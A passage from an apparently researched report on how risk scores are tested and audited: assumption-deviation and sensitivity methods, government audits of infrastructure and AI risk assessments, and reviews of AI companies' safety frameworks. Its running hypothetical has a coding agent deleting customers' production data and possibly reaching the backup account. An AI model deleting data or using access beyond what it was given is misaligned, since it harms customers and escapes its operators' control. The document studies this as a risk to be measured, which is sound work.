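The scores for A rest on three recorded assumptions, and each could be false. In 2013 Terje Aven proposed that analysts assess "assumption deviation risk", the risk that reality departs from an assumption and changes the result. For each assumption, they judge how large the departure might be, how probable it is, how it would affect the consequences, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is. An ordinary "what if" test covers only the effect on the consequences. Khorsandi and Aven (2017), in *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments*, present the idea as an addition to sensitivity analysis.

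In *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, Berner and Flage (2016) combine three judgements about each assumption: how likely it is to be wrong, how much the calculated risk would change, and how good the underlying knowledge is. The combinations form six classes, which guide how analysts treat the assumption. They adjusted the method after trying it on a lifting operation in the oil and gas industry.

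A later version adds a quantity that suits risk scores well. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, define the "margin of deviation" as how far an assumption can be off before the decision changes. They applied the method to flooding at a nuclear power plant. For A, the margins up to the extreme band are small:

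| Assumption | Value assumed | A becomes extreme at about |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3 deletes data as often as version 2.2 did | 3 deletions a year | 6 deletions a year |
| Real restores fail as often as drills | 1 in 60 | 1 in 30 |
| Whatever makes the agent delete data does not also damage the backup | never | 1 deletion in 50 |

The company can check how well its data rule out these values. If version 2.2's true rate were six data deletions a year, there would still be two or fewer in eight months about 24% of the time. If the true failure rate for restores were one in 30, 60 drills would produce at most one failure about 40% of the time. The company therefore has too little data to rule out true rates twice as high, although these percentages are not the probability that the rates are that high. A could also be medium, which would require a failure rate of one in 300. At that rate,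 60 drills would produce at least one failure about 18% of the time.

The assumption about the backup is the most fragile. If 2% of deletions also destroyed the backup, the expected number of permanent losses would be 3 × (2% + 98% × 1/60), or about 0.11 a year, which means a chance just above 10% of at least one loss in a year. The company has seen only two deletions and restored both, which is very little evidence against a 2% rate. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues would probably call this assumption "very critical", the most serious of their three grades. They use it when an assumption rests on weak knowledge and a departure from it could push the risk past the safety limit. The company could test the assumption fairly cheaply by giving the agent faulty instructions in a test environment and seeing whether it can reach the backup.

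Bani-Mustafa and colleagues measure a deviation as a percentage of the assumed value. Here the assumed value is zero, so the margin has to be an absolute number instead.

They also treat cautious assumptions differently according to the decision. If a company compares a risk with a fixed limit, it only has to worry that the risk is higher than assessed. If it compares two options, a cautious assumption can mislead, because the option assessed more cautiously looks worse than it is. The Australian instruction to choose the higher rating when in doubt is therefore sensible for deciding whether a full assessment is needed, but less so for ranking risks.

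These methods can only test assumptions that somebody has noticed. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* (Flage and Askeland, 2020) distinguishes explicit assumptions from tacit ones, such as those behind a probability judgement. An engineer who says "about 5%" may take for granted that customers will keep using the agent as they do now. One way to uncover this assumption is to ask her what would have to happen for the figure to be 50%.

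A company also cannot examine every assumption behind 200 risks. *Managing Assumptions in Climate Risk Assessments Using Assumption-Based Planning* (2025) makes this point about climate risk and extends it to risk assessment generally. It proposes that organisations monitor their assumptions over time and prepare strategies for when one fails. It also reports a preliminary finding that flood risk assessments treat assumptions inadequately, which makes it hard to know how new knowledge affects their results. For A, monitoring could be as simple as an automatic alert when anyone gives the agent access to the backup account.

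### Asking whether it is the right question

In sensitivity auditing, unlike in all these tests, reviewers examine the question that the assessors set out to answer. Saltelli and colleagues designed it for mathematical models that governments use in policy, but *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* argues that it applies to any policy-relevant number, which would include many risk scores.

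Under its seven rules, an auditor should check for mathematics used to impress, hidden assumptions, and understated or exaggerated uncertainty. The analysts should find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do, open their work to others, make sure they are calculating the right thing, and vary all the uncertain inputs together.

The Dutch government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical link between the two were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of about 110. As Saltelli and colleagues recount, other researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind this figure and asked experts, including some from the institute, to rank them. The assumptions expected to influence the result most also had the weakest support. Causation ranked first. The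 most troublesome assumptions came with numbers borrowed from other disciplines, so an analyst who varied only the institute's own steps would have missed them.

The rule about calculating the right thing concerns how the problem is framed. Saltelli and colleagues call it a "type III error" when the framing leaves out people with a legitimate stake in the problem. For example, A's impact score measures the company's loss. A small customer could go out of business after losing its database while the company pays a modest claim, and changing the impact score from 4 to 5 would not reveal this. An auditor might also ask why the agent has permission to delete production data. To catch such errors, Saltelli and colleagues want reviewers to include people from other disciplines and people who are affected.

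This kind of review takes time, and people can abuse it. Saltelli and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking to delay regulation. A developer that dislikes an outside assessor's score could similarly demand another round of assumption hunting. A company can limit the problem by deciding beforehand which risks to audit and when each audit ends.

### What the tests can miss

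The ranges in a sensitivity analysis are also judgements, and an assessor who wants a stable band can always get one by choosing narrow ranges. Edward Leamer, an economist whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, calls a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions is "wide enough to be credible" and the range of results is "narrow enough to be useful".

Sincere analysts make the same mistake. Engineers who modelled the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada assumed that water would seep through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which meant that some water had travelled at around three metres a year, about 3,000 times the top of the range. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the engineers had modelled the rock as uniform, although it had cracks. Their model had 286 parts,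 but varying the seepage rate within the assumed range would not have revealed the problem.

A sensitivity analysis also cannot include a scenario that nobody listed. The hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses could have varied all their scores without finding the gap. Krisper considers missing factors a problem for fully quantitative methods too, and mentions regular feedback from real events as a way to detect them. Analysts may also test whatever is easiest to vary, which Saltelli and colleagues compare to a drunkard looking for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

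Summarising the test with an average score can also mislead, because the average depends on the numbers chosen to label the levels. Suppose three assessors score one risk 1, 3 and 5 and another risk 3, 3 and 4. The second has the higher average, 3.3 against 3. If the levels are relabelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which keeps their order, the first has the higher average, 217 against 58. Averaging the final products can mislead too. In the contrived case where exactly one of A's two scores is always wrong, the average product is 12, which looks high, although the probability of "high" is zero. The probabilities of the bands avoid this problem because they are sums of the probabilities of cells, not averages of levels.

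*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (2017) avoids averages in another way. It keeps every expert's rating and ranks one threat above another if more experts rate it as high, so they don't have to agree on a single score. The matrix has ranks on its axes, from 1 to the number of threats. These ranks are enough to decide what to look at first, but they depend on which other threats are on the list, so the worst of ten trivial threats still gets the top rank.

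### What to report

Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to log how sensitive each result is to its critical assumptions. An entry such as "moderately sensitive" would arguably satisfy this without helping anyone. A useful entry names the change that flips the decision and gives evidence on how plausible that change is. For A, it might read:

> The risk is in the High band. It would be Extreme if the yearly chance of a permanent deletion were above 10% (our best estimate is 5%). Twice as many deletions, twice as many failed restores, or one deletion in 50 that also destroys the backup would be enough to make it Extreme. Our data don't rule out any of these. The risk would be Medium if the chance were below 1%, which is possible but less likely. The loss estimate affects the band only if the loss is below $5.5 million or above $173 million. We did not test how data that the agent corrupts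 without deleting would affect the result.

And for C:

> The risk is rated medium. It would be high if the yearly chance were above 0.1%. Two of the five experts put the chance above 0.1%, and the median estimate is 0.08%. The rating would be low if the "low" band ended at a score of 5. All of these ratings use an impact score of 5.

The earlier three-step estimate for C (50% × 1% × 10%) shows which inputs could change C's band, which the panel's figures cannot. Doubling the chance that a capable group tries, or the chance that it succeeds, would bring C to the boundary of likelihood level 2. The chance that the model helps would have to rise to 100% to have the same effect. If the other two figures are roughly right, the company would therefore learn more about C's band from studying attackers and their chances of success than from testing the model's abilities again.

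An item on a ranked list should often be given a range of places rather than a single place. Lo Piano and colleagues criticise the organisers of PISA, the international school test, for publishing only the standard error of each country's score and leaving out other sources of uncertainty, such as which pupils schools exclude. A full analysis might place a country anywhere between fifth and twentieth. On the hypothetical company's list of five risks, C is last by the product of its scores and second by expected loss at the midpoints. A manager who sees only one of these places will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

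If there is a 40% chance that C belongs in the high band, the company can leave its score at medium and still add the safeguards that a high risk would require, because these cost far less than a catastrophic attack would. The company should then record in the file that it added them as a precaution, so that a later reader does not conclude from them that somebody scored the risk as high.

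## How auditors test risk scores, and what they found in government

The hypothetical company's record for its coding agent (risk A) cites an agent log, 60 restore drills and a finance memo. An auditor cannot tell from the record alone whether the log shows two deletions or somebody left out a third. She has to open the cited files for enough scores to judge the whole list.

### An audit, step by step

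The auditor chooses the scores herself, because a company asked for examples will probably offer its best ones. From a list of 200 risks, she might take 30 at random. A sample of that size would miss every untraceable score about 3% of the time if there were 20 of them, but about 72% of the time if there were only two. She therefore also checks every risk with an impact score of 5, such as the catastrophic attack (risk C). She reports those results separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate for the whole list.

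She then follows each score back to its evidence. For A, she starts with the score of 3, finds the 5% estimate behind it, and opens the log and drill results to see whether they give that figure. She also checks that the log covers version 2.2 and the stated months, and that 5% falls within level 3 on the scale in force at the time. If she has to ask the author what a line means, she notes a gap, even if the answer is good.

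Working backwards only leads to evidence that somebody chose to cite, so she also works forwards. She picks items from the incident system, the test reports and the customer complaints, and looks for the scores that each should have affected. Financial auditors also check in both directions. They trace ledger entries to invoices to catch invented entries, and invoices to the ledger to catch missing ones. At the hypothetical company, she might find a July test in which the agent reached the backup account. This would show that A's most fragile assumption is false, but if nobody cited the test, readers of the record would not know. She might also find an incident that matches no risk on the list, as happened with omitted doses in the hospital incident reports.

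Next, a second assessor scores some of the risks without seeing the first assessor's scores. The auditor provides the scenario, the period, the evidence and the scale, but removes the chosen levels, the arguments about neighbouring levels, the dissent and the revision history, since each of these reveals the score. If the second assessor cannot choose a level because the file lacks something, the score is not traceable. If the second assessor chooses a different level, the score is not reproducible, and the auditor does not yet know which assessor is closer to the truth.

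The percentage of matching scores can overstate how well assessors agree, because some scores match by chance. Suppose two assessors each give 60% of the risks a 3, 20% a 2 and 20% a 4. If they assigned those scores at random, they would agree on 44% of the risks (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 60%, their kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44), or about 0.29, which is well below the five benchmark reviewers' 0.53.

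Finally, the auditor checks changes and approvals. She compares the date of each change with the date of the evidence for it, and looks for scores that fell below a band limit shortly before a launch decision. A's likelihood rose from 2 to 3 after two deletions, which makes sense, but a fall from 3 to 2 the day before a launch meeting, with no new evidence, would need an explanation. She also checks that the approver was not the author, had the authority to approve, and saw the version now on file. Any risk no longer on the list needs a recorded reason.

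### Missing, unexplained and unsupported scores

An audit can turn up three kinds of failure, which need different remedies:

| Failure | How it might look for risk A | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing score | The list names the risk and its safeguards but gives no likelihood. | Somebody has to estimate the likelihood. |
| Unexplained score | Likelihood 3, "team judgement". | The assessors write down their reasons, or score the risk again if nobody remembers them. |
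| Unsupported score | Likelihood 3, citing a log from a different product. | The assessors find better evidence or change the score. |

A simple count of failures can mislead. If an organisation never records its reasons, auditors cannot find any that fail to support a score, so its results may appear to worsen in the first year it keeps proper records. A score can also be correct even when an auditor finds that the cited evidence does not justify it.

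An auditor can find missing scores mostly by reading the assessment, but finding unsupported ones also requires the underlying files and enough knowledge of the subject to judge them. Public audits have therefore produced more evidence about missing scores than about unsupported ones.

### The audit of 17 AI risk assessments

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers assessments of the risks that AI poses to critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and food supplies. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the nine agencies responsible for protecting this infrastructure to assess those risks within 90 days and then every year. By January 2024, they had sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector.

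GAO drew six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment and had experts inside and outside GAO confirm the selection. It rated an activity as fully addressed if an assessment covered all its elements, partially addressed if it covered some, and not addressed if it covered none.

| Activity | Fully addressed | The other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | 2 partially |
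| Identify the uses of AI | 17 of 17 | none |
| Identify the risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk from likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | 17 partially or not at all |
| Identify safeguards | 16 of 17 | 1 not at all |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 of 17 | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

The agencies earned 48 of a possible 102 full ratings. All 48 were for describing the method, listing uses of AI or listing safeguards, none of which requires estimating a probability or the size of a harm.

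Only one assessment identified the likelihood of its risks. It still did not get a full rating for identifying risks, so it must have fallen short on threats, vulnerabilities or impact. No assessment had a measure that reflected both likelihood and impact. The agencies mostly had no scores, so the audit gives little information about whether they could have explained or supported them.

An agency could earn one of the 15 full ratings for method without estimating any likelihoods. It had to state its purpose and scope, its sources, its analytical approach, and any constraints or assumptions. It could do so by explaining that it was responding to the president's order, had reviewed the literature and consulted industry, and had used the department's list of AI risk categories. A reviewer who reads only the methods section of a risk assessment could easily overlook the missing likelihoods.

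The missing scores also made the lists of safeguards less useful. Agencies proposed sensible measures, such as testing AI systems, adding backup systems and installing kill switches. But one assessment did not link its safeguards against attacks that use AI to particular risks. Another mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable but named none of them. GAO attributes these gaps partly to the missing risk levels. Nobody can record how much a safeguard is supposed to lower a risk unless the risk has a starting score and is linked to the safeguard.

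GAO published the overall pattern of ratings but not which agency received which rating, because the assessments may contain sensitive information. Readers therefore cannot trace a rating back to an assessment.

### Why the scores were missing

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. Most also found it hard to identify uses of AI, because the uses were changing quickly and there was little data on them or their risks. Officials at the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinated the work, said they had focused on identifying uses of AI and the risks relevant to each.

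Most agencies had also followed a template and guidance that DHS issued in late 2023, which did not include the likelihood of a risk, the level of risk, or the matching of safeguards to risks. These three omissions match the three activities for which no agency earned a full rating.

The template is the most convincing of these explanations, because officials with only 90 days to complete an assessment will usually just fill in the form they are given. The lack of data is a weaker excuse for leaving out likelihood, since judgement-based scores are meant for cases where data is scarce. An agency could have entered a wide range, rated the strength of knowledge as weak and explained why. Still, the audit cannot prove that a better template would have led to better scores, because every agency had the same deadline and the same shortage of data.

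DHS and CISA improved the template in August 2024 by adding room for percentages or rankings and linking safeguards to uses of AI, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. Another DHS framework in November 2024 covered impact but, according to CISA officials, not likelihood. GAO's single recommendation was that DHS should quickly close the gaps in its guidance and template and share the result with all the agencies. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

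The recommendation was still open in February 2026, when GAO recorded a new expected completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS explained that a March 2025 executive order had paused the wider infrastructure policy during a review of federal preparedness. DHS did not expect final guidance from that review before June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out the changes. President Trump had also revoked the original AI order in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. If DHS meets the new date, it will have taken more than two years to correct the guidance and template.

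### Standards the department already had

DHS did not lack a standard for risk assessments. In its National Infrastructure Protection Plan of 2009, DHS set four criteria:

- **Documented:** the assessment shows what information the analysts used and how they combined it. Assumptions, weights and "subjective judgments" must be transparent to users, and the analysts state the period and the type of decision that the assessment is for.
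- **Reproducible:** different analysts get comparable results. The method keeps subjective judgements few and limits their effect, and leaves value judgements to the decision-makers.
- **Defensible:** the parts fit together logically and contain no significant errors, and the analysts report their uncertainty.
- **Complete:** the analysts assess consequence, vulnerability and threat for every scenario.

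"Documented" is close to traceability as defined here, although its wording does not require naming the person who made each judgement. "Defensible" combines reporting uncertainty honestly with avoiding significant errors, which are better kept separate because an analyst can do the first without the second.

Analysts can also appear to meet the demand for few subjective judgements by moving them into fixed weights and default values, as *CORTEX* does.

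For risk calculations, the plan generally treats threat as the likelihood that somebody attempts an attack or that a hazard occurs, so an assessment without any likelihood could not be complete. CISA's *Executing a Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Approach*, a supplement to the 2013 edition of the plan, keeps the first three criteria almost word for word but drops "complete". The supplement allows assessors to consider threat, vulnerability and consequence without quantifying them, and it recommends simple, defensible methods over complicated ones. This is reasonable advice, but assessors who use a verbal scale still have to choose between "unlikely" and "likely".

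### Homeland security in 2010

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) is a better source on unexplained and unsupported scores. Congress requested the review, and a committee of experts examined six of the department's models and processes. The committee found that in most cases the department had not met its own criteria, especially those on documentation, reproducibility and defensibility. It found most of the models complex and "poorly documented", so neither decision-makers nor other analysts could see how they worked.

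DHS's ratings of chemical plants are the clearest example of unexplained scores. More than 29,000 facilities with large amounts of dangerous chemicals filled in a questionnaire. DHS judged about 6,400 of them risky enough to regulate and sorted these into four preliminary tiers. The ratings seemed to depend almost entirely on possible casualties, but the committee could not determine exactly how DHS had defined risk or what part threat and vulnerability played. The committee received only briefing slides, which nobody could have used to check why one plant was in a higher tier than another.

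The formulas for security grants were easier to follow, but the numbers in them had little support. For most of its risk-based programmes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) weighted threat at 20% and consequences at 80%. It set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff and time to assess each one. This removed vulnerability from the calculation. Consequences depended mostly on population, so the committee concluded that the formula roughly measured how many people lived in a place, and advised FEMA to say so openly.

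For some programmes, FEMA had lowered the weight of threat to 10% so that the results would depend less on assumptions about terrorists. This explains why FEMA lowered the weight, but not why it chose 10% instead of 5% or 15%. A rationale record has the same gap when it supports a score of 3 without ruling out a 2 or a 4. The committee thought the weights had been chosen ad hoc and recommended that outside experts review them.

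A well-recorded calculation can still produce an unsupported claim, as happened with a method for rating the security of whole districts. Experts scored and weighted features such as fences, gates and parking, and the analysts averaged the results into a regional index. In an invented example for downtown Chicago, extra security raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78. The presenters described this rise as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability".

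The index, which measured protection, had risen by 31.06%, but this didn't mean that vulnerability had fallen by 31%. If 100 stood for perfect protection and vulnerability were the gap between the index and 100, vulnerability would have fallen by 34%. The committee asked whether the figure referred to expected losses, casualties or something else, and found no clear answer. It also pointed out that with an error of 20% either way, the first index could be 63 and the second 55, which would turn the rise into a fall. In a related briefing, a metal fence with barbed wire scored 71 and a six-foot wooden fence scored 13. None of the officials present could say whether the ratio between the two scores meant anything.

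### When the user cannot see the inputs

The department assessed the risks of biological and chemical terrorism. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which buys vaccines and drugs for such attacks, needed to trace the results and declined to rely on them. HHS staff had received a document without the software or the main input data, so they could not change an assumption and see how the results changed. The chemical assessment also did not state how much of the agent the imagined attackers would release into the air.

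The health officials wanted, for example, to group all the attacks that would leave victims needing help to breathe, because the same equipment would serve for all of them. One official said the department could make much better decisions with the database and the intermediate results. Only the contractor that had built the biological model could run it. A DHS representative replied that other customers, including the Department of Defense, were satisfied. The committee did not consider this a reason to dismiss the complaint. Customers who never try to vary the inputs may well not notice that they don't have them.

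The committee was also concerned about how the department used experts to judge terrorist threats. Experts took part when they were available, so different people made the judgements at different times. The committee wanted the department to write down what each expert assumed about attackers' intentions and abilities, and to track how often those assumptions proved correct. It also asked the department to record dissenting views and whether they came from different information or different assumptions.

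### Checking records is not checking accuracy

The committee rated the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes much more highly, judging them to be near the state of the art. Their builders identify the assumptions clearly, take the inputs from historical data or well-documented expert estimates, and frequently compare predictions with what happened. Even so, the committee notes that results from mature risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more.

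The department also missed chances to test its models against events. Its analysts had projected the economic damage from Hurricane Ike, which struck Texas in 2008, but nobody compared the projection with the actual damage. The modellers said this was because the storm took a different path from the one they had assumed. They could have rerun the model with the actual path, as the committee suggested. Even if an auditor could trace every input to the original projection, that would not show whether the model was accurate.

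The developers of a model used by the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey relied on a weaker test. Experts rated possible targets on many factors, and the model multiplied and added the ratings. When the committee asked about validation, the developers said that experts had not seen the model produce counterintuitive results, or that the team had adjusted it when it did. A model adjusted this way will mostly confirm what the experts already believe. The contractors could estimate the uncertainty in the results but normally did not show it to users.

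The Port Authority was happy with the model, and the committee agreed that it imposed a useful discipline. In one project, a computer simulation showed that a bomb could do more damage than the authority's engineers had expected. The authority then compared several combinations of reinforcement and security, and chose one that fitted its budget. The simulation improved on the engineers' intuition, but it does not validate the many ratings of how attractive each target is to terrorists.

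This review is more than 15 years old and mostly concerns terrorism, so it is not evidence of how the department scores AI risks today. But analysts in both fields have to score rare events caused by people who adapt to defences, with little data and few experts to consult.

### Ratings of federal buildings

Government auditors have also examined how agencies rate the risk of attacks on their own buildings. A standard set by an interagency committee led by DHS requires agencies to consider 31 events, such as arson, kidnapping and a vehicle bomb, and to assess the threat, vulnerability and consequences of specific events. GAO's *Federal Facility Security* (2014) compared the methods of nine agencies with this standard and found that six of the nine did not meet it.

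The three agencies whose methods met the standard were the Departments of Energy, Justice and State, which used them for 156 buildings. The nine agencies had about 52,500 buildings, so these methods covered about 0.3% of them. GAO had not chosen the agencies as a representative sample, so the figure can't be generalized to the rest of the government. Five of the other six agencies left at least one component of risk unassessed, so scores were again missing. Three of the six did not know that their methods fell short. The interagency committee had not told them because it did not monitor compliance; it had seven full-time employees and other priorities.

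Some agencies had practical reasons for leaving events out. The Department of Veterans Affairs rated only six kinds of event, such as assaults, thefts and explosive devices, because its officials found a short list more useful. Six relevant entries may well help a hospital guard more than 31. According to an official of the interagency committee, the standard allows agencies to omit events that do not apply, as long as they document the change. An auditor could then tell whether an agency had considered an event before omitting it.

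The Justice Department's method comes closest to a rule for traceable scores. Each event starts with baseline ratings from 1 to 5, which the assessor raises or lowers to fit the building. The assessor must document the reason for every adjustment, but doesn't have to justify all 31 sets of ratings from scratch.

A weakness of the rule is that it does not require a reason when the assessor leaves the baseline rating unchanged. At a building with security level 3, every event starts with a consequence rating of 3, whether it is a kidnapping or a vehicle bomb. If the assessor keeps that 3 without comment, a reader cannot tell whether she considered it and agreed or never looked at it. A line such as "baseline kept, because the building has no public car park" would show that she considered it.

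The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the six agencies that fell short, calculated a building's vulnerability score as the percentage of relevant protective measures it had. A building with 25 of the 50 measures relevant to an attack by a gunman scored 50%. Anyone with the checklist can trace and repeat that score. But the method gives every measure equal weight, and it gives buildings with more protection higher "vulnerability" scores, so a reader who does not know the rule could easily mistake 90% for a bad result.

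Later findings were no better. In *Federal Facility Security* (2017), GAO found that none of four more agencies had a method that fully met the standard. GAO has since listed at least one recommendation from that audit as implemented, so agencies can fix such problems. In a separate audit, GAO found that the General Services Administration, which manages many federal buildings, had checked the security controls on the computer systems that run its buildings but had not fully assessed threat, vulnerability and consequences. The AI assessments of 2024 had a similar gap, because they described safeguards without measuring the risk those safeguards were meant to reduce.

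All these building audits tested methods against a standard. An agency could pass because its method requires all the right ratings, even if its assessors fill them in carelessly. To detect that, an auditor would have to select individual ratings, check the evidence for them and have someone score the same buildings again.

### British national risk scores

The public register described earlier is based on the British government's confidential National Security Risk Assessment. A House of Lords committee examined the assessment in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) and criticised the government's approach as centralised and opaque.

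The 2017 public register put the possible deaths from an emerging infectious disease at up to 100, based on outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola, and those from pandemic influenza at up to 750,000. Covid-19, which was not influenza, went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK. Publishing the reasoning did not make the estimate right, but it let readers see the assumption that a new disease would spread no further in Britain than those earlier ones had, and a reviewer could have challenged that assumption before 2020.

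## What reviews found in industry and at AI developers

Drug makers have scored risks for decades, often with failure mode and effects analysis. In 2023 the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, revised its guideline on risk management, now Q9(R1), partly because the scores were too subjective. The council accepted that companies can't eliminate subjectivity and asked them to control it, for example by addressing bias and using relevant data. In banking, the UK Financial Conduct Authority complained in a May 2021 letter to retail banks that firms had failed to record why they rated their remaining financial-crime risk as they did.

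Those regulators can demand a company's internal files, but outside reviewers of AI developers mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. When a score is missing from the published material, reviewers can seldom tell whether the company has one on file.

### Twelve published frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks, policies that explain how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the twelve companies that did so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SaferAI's reviewers rated each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that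 adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54%.

None of the twelve companies publishes severity or probability scores for its risk models. A risk model here is a step-by-step account of how an AI capability could lead to harm, like the three-step estimate for the hypothetical company's risk C, a catastrophic attack. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways. xAI lists five steps by which somebody could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, but does not say how probable it thinks any of them is. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but does not connect these ratings to a risk model.

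The frameworks also leave out probability when they state how much risk the company will accept. The reviewers would prefer a statement such as "less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what chance of such an event it would tolerate.

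Without a stated tolerance, nobody outside the company can judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The reviewers found no framework with a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as letting through at most 1% of attacks. They also found none that showed in advance why its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the company's limit.

Part of the explanation may be that nobody yet knows how to do this well. A company that copied the best existing practices would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can copy committees and audits from banks, but a probability for an unprecedented attack is harder to justify.

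Companies also revise their frameworks without explaining the changes. According to the reviewers, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. There may be a good reason for dropping the thresholds, but an auditor who found such a change in a risk list would ask for the reason in writing.

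### Tracing the reviewers' own percentages

The 780 ratings are judgement-based scores too. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and each level has a written description. For example, 25% is "partially addressed with limited information" and 50% is "moderately addressed with decent information". The reviewers admit that the boundary between these levels is not always clear.

For every rating, the reviewers publish quotations from the framework, their reasons and suggested improvements, more than 100,000 words in total. xAI got 50% for defining its tolerance in words. The reviewers gave it credit for setting a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, and withheld the rest because xAI sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. Because readers can look up these reasons, the score is traceable by the definition used here.

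It is less clear whether someone else would reach the same scores. One researcher made the first ratings for three of the groups, another made those for governance, and two colleagues then checked them all. The team revised the ratings until few disagreements remained. This is weaker than a blind second scoring because the colleagues could see the ratings they were checking. The account of the process also does not include how often people disagreed at the start.

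The weights reflect the reviewers' view of what matters, and they affect the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% because it scores higher on governance (49% against 35%), while OpenAI scores higher on risk identification and risk analysis. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the other groups sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. G42, an Emirati company, is third with 24%, but on the three groups other than governance it averages just under 20%, while Meta and Google DeepMind each average about 23%. The reviewers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

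An earlier set of ratings shows that scores are difficult to follow over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the non-profit's AI Safety Index of July 2025, gave five companies percentage scores on what appears to be the same list of criteria. xAI scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, and anyone can recompute that figure. Three criteria scored at 90%, 75% and 50% average about 72%, and this average counts for 80% of the result. The remaining 20% is for a process that xAI did not describe, so it adds nothing.

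Meta and xAI both scored 90% in July for defining their risk tolerance at least in words. In the later SaferAI study, Meta scored 75% and xAI 50%. xAI had replaced its framework in the meantime, but the criterion had also changed. In July it required a tolerance covering "most" risks, and the later version requires "all". This change could account for much of xAI's drop, since the company was marked down for a single uncovered category. The reviewers say they keep their method fixed so that scores can be compared over time. Readers could check this if a dated copy of the criteria appeared next to each set of scores.

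The total scores also changed considerably. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Meta scored 33% for identifying risks and xAI scored 5%. In the later study, they scored 23% and 22%. The percentages alone don't show how much of the change comes from new frameworks, reworded criteria or different judgements by the assessors.

Other scorecards differ from SaferAI's because they rate different things. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI counts only commitments in a company's framework, and Google DeepMind's contains many phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two also count safety research and the documents that companies publish with their models. None of these rankings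 measures how safe a company's models are. SaferAI, for instance, gives credit for having a capability threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch anything dangerous.

### NVIDIA's 64-point score

The 64-point formula quoted earlier, frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability), belongs to NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models and also publishes models of its own. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the version that applies from August 2025, with a table of the permitted values:

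| Component | Lowest | In between | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | very low probability: 1 | low: 2; medium: 3 | high: 4 |
| Duration | transient: 0.5 | intermittent: 1 | permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | gradual: 0.5 | rapid: 1 | instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | easily detectable: 0.5 | hard to detect: 1 | latent fault: 2 |
| Predictability | localised: 0.5 | uniform: 1 | random: 2 |

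This explains how a score can be as low as 1, which was unclear from the formula alone. The smallest product is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the largest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The table only partly addresses the reviewers' complaint that they could not see how NVIDIA arrives at each value. It turns words into numbers but has no rule for choosing the word. It sets no threshold for what yearly chance counts as "high", or for how long a harm has to last before it stops being "transient". Two engineers with the same evidence could easily pick different words, and the formula would multiply the difference.

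The choice of components is a bigger problem. Severity depends only on how long the harm lasts and how fast it begins, so the number of people harmed hardly affects the score, except perhaps through the word "localised" under predictability. The instant and permanent loss of one customer's holiday photos gets the maximum severity of 4, while an epidemic that kills a million people but builds up gradually gets 2.5.

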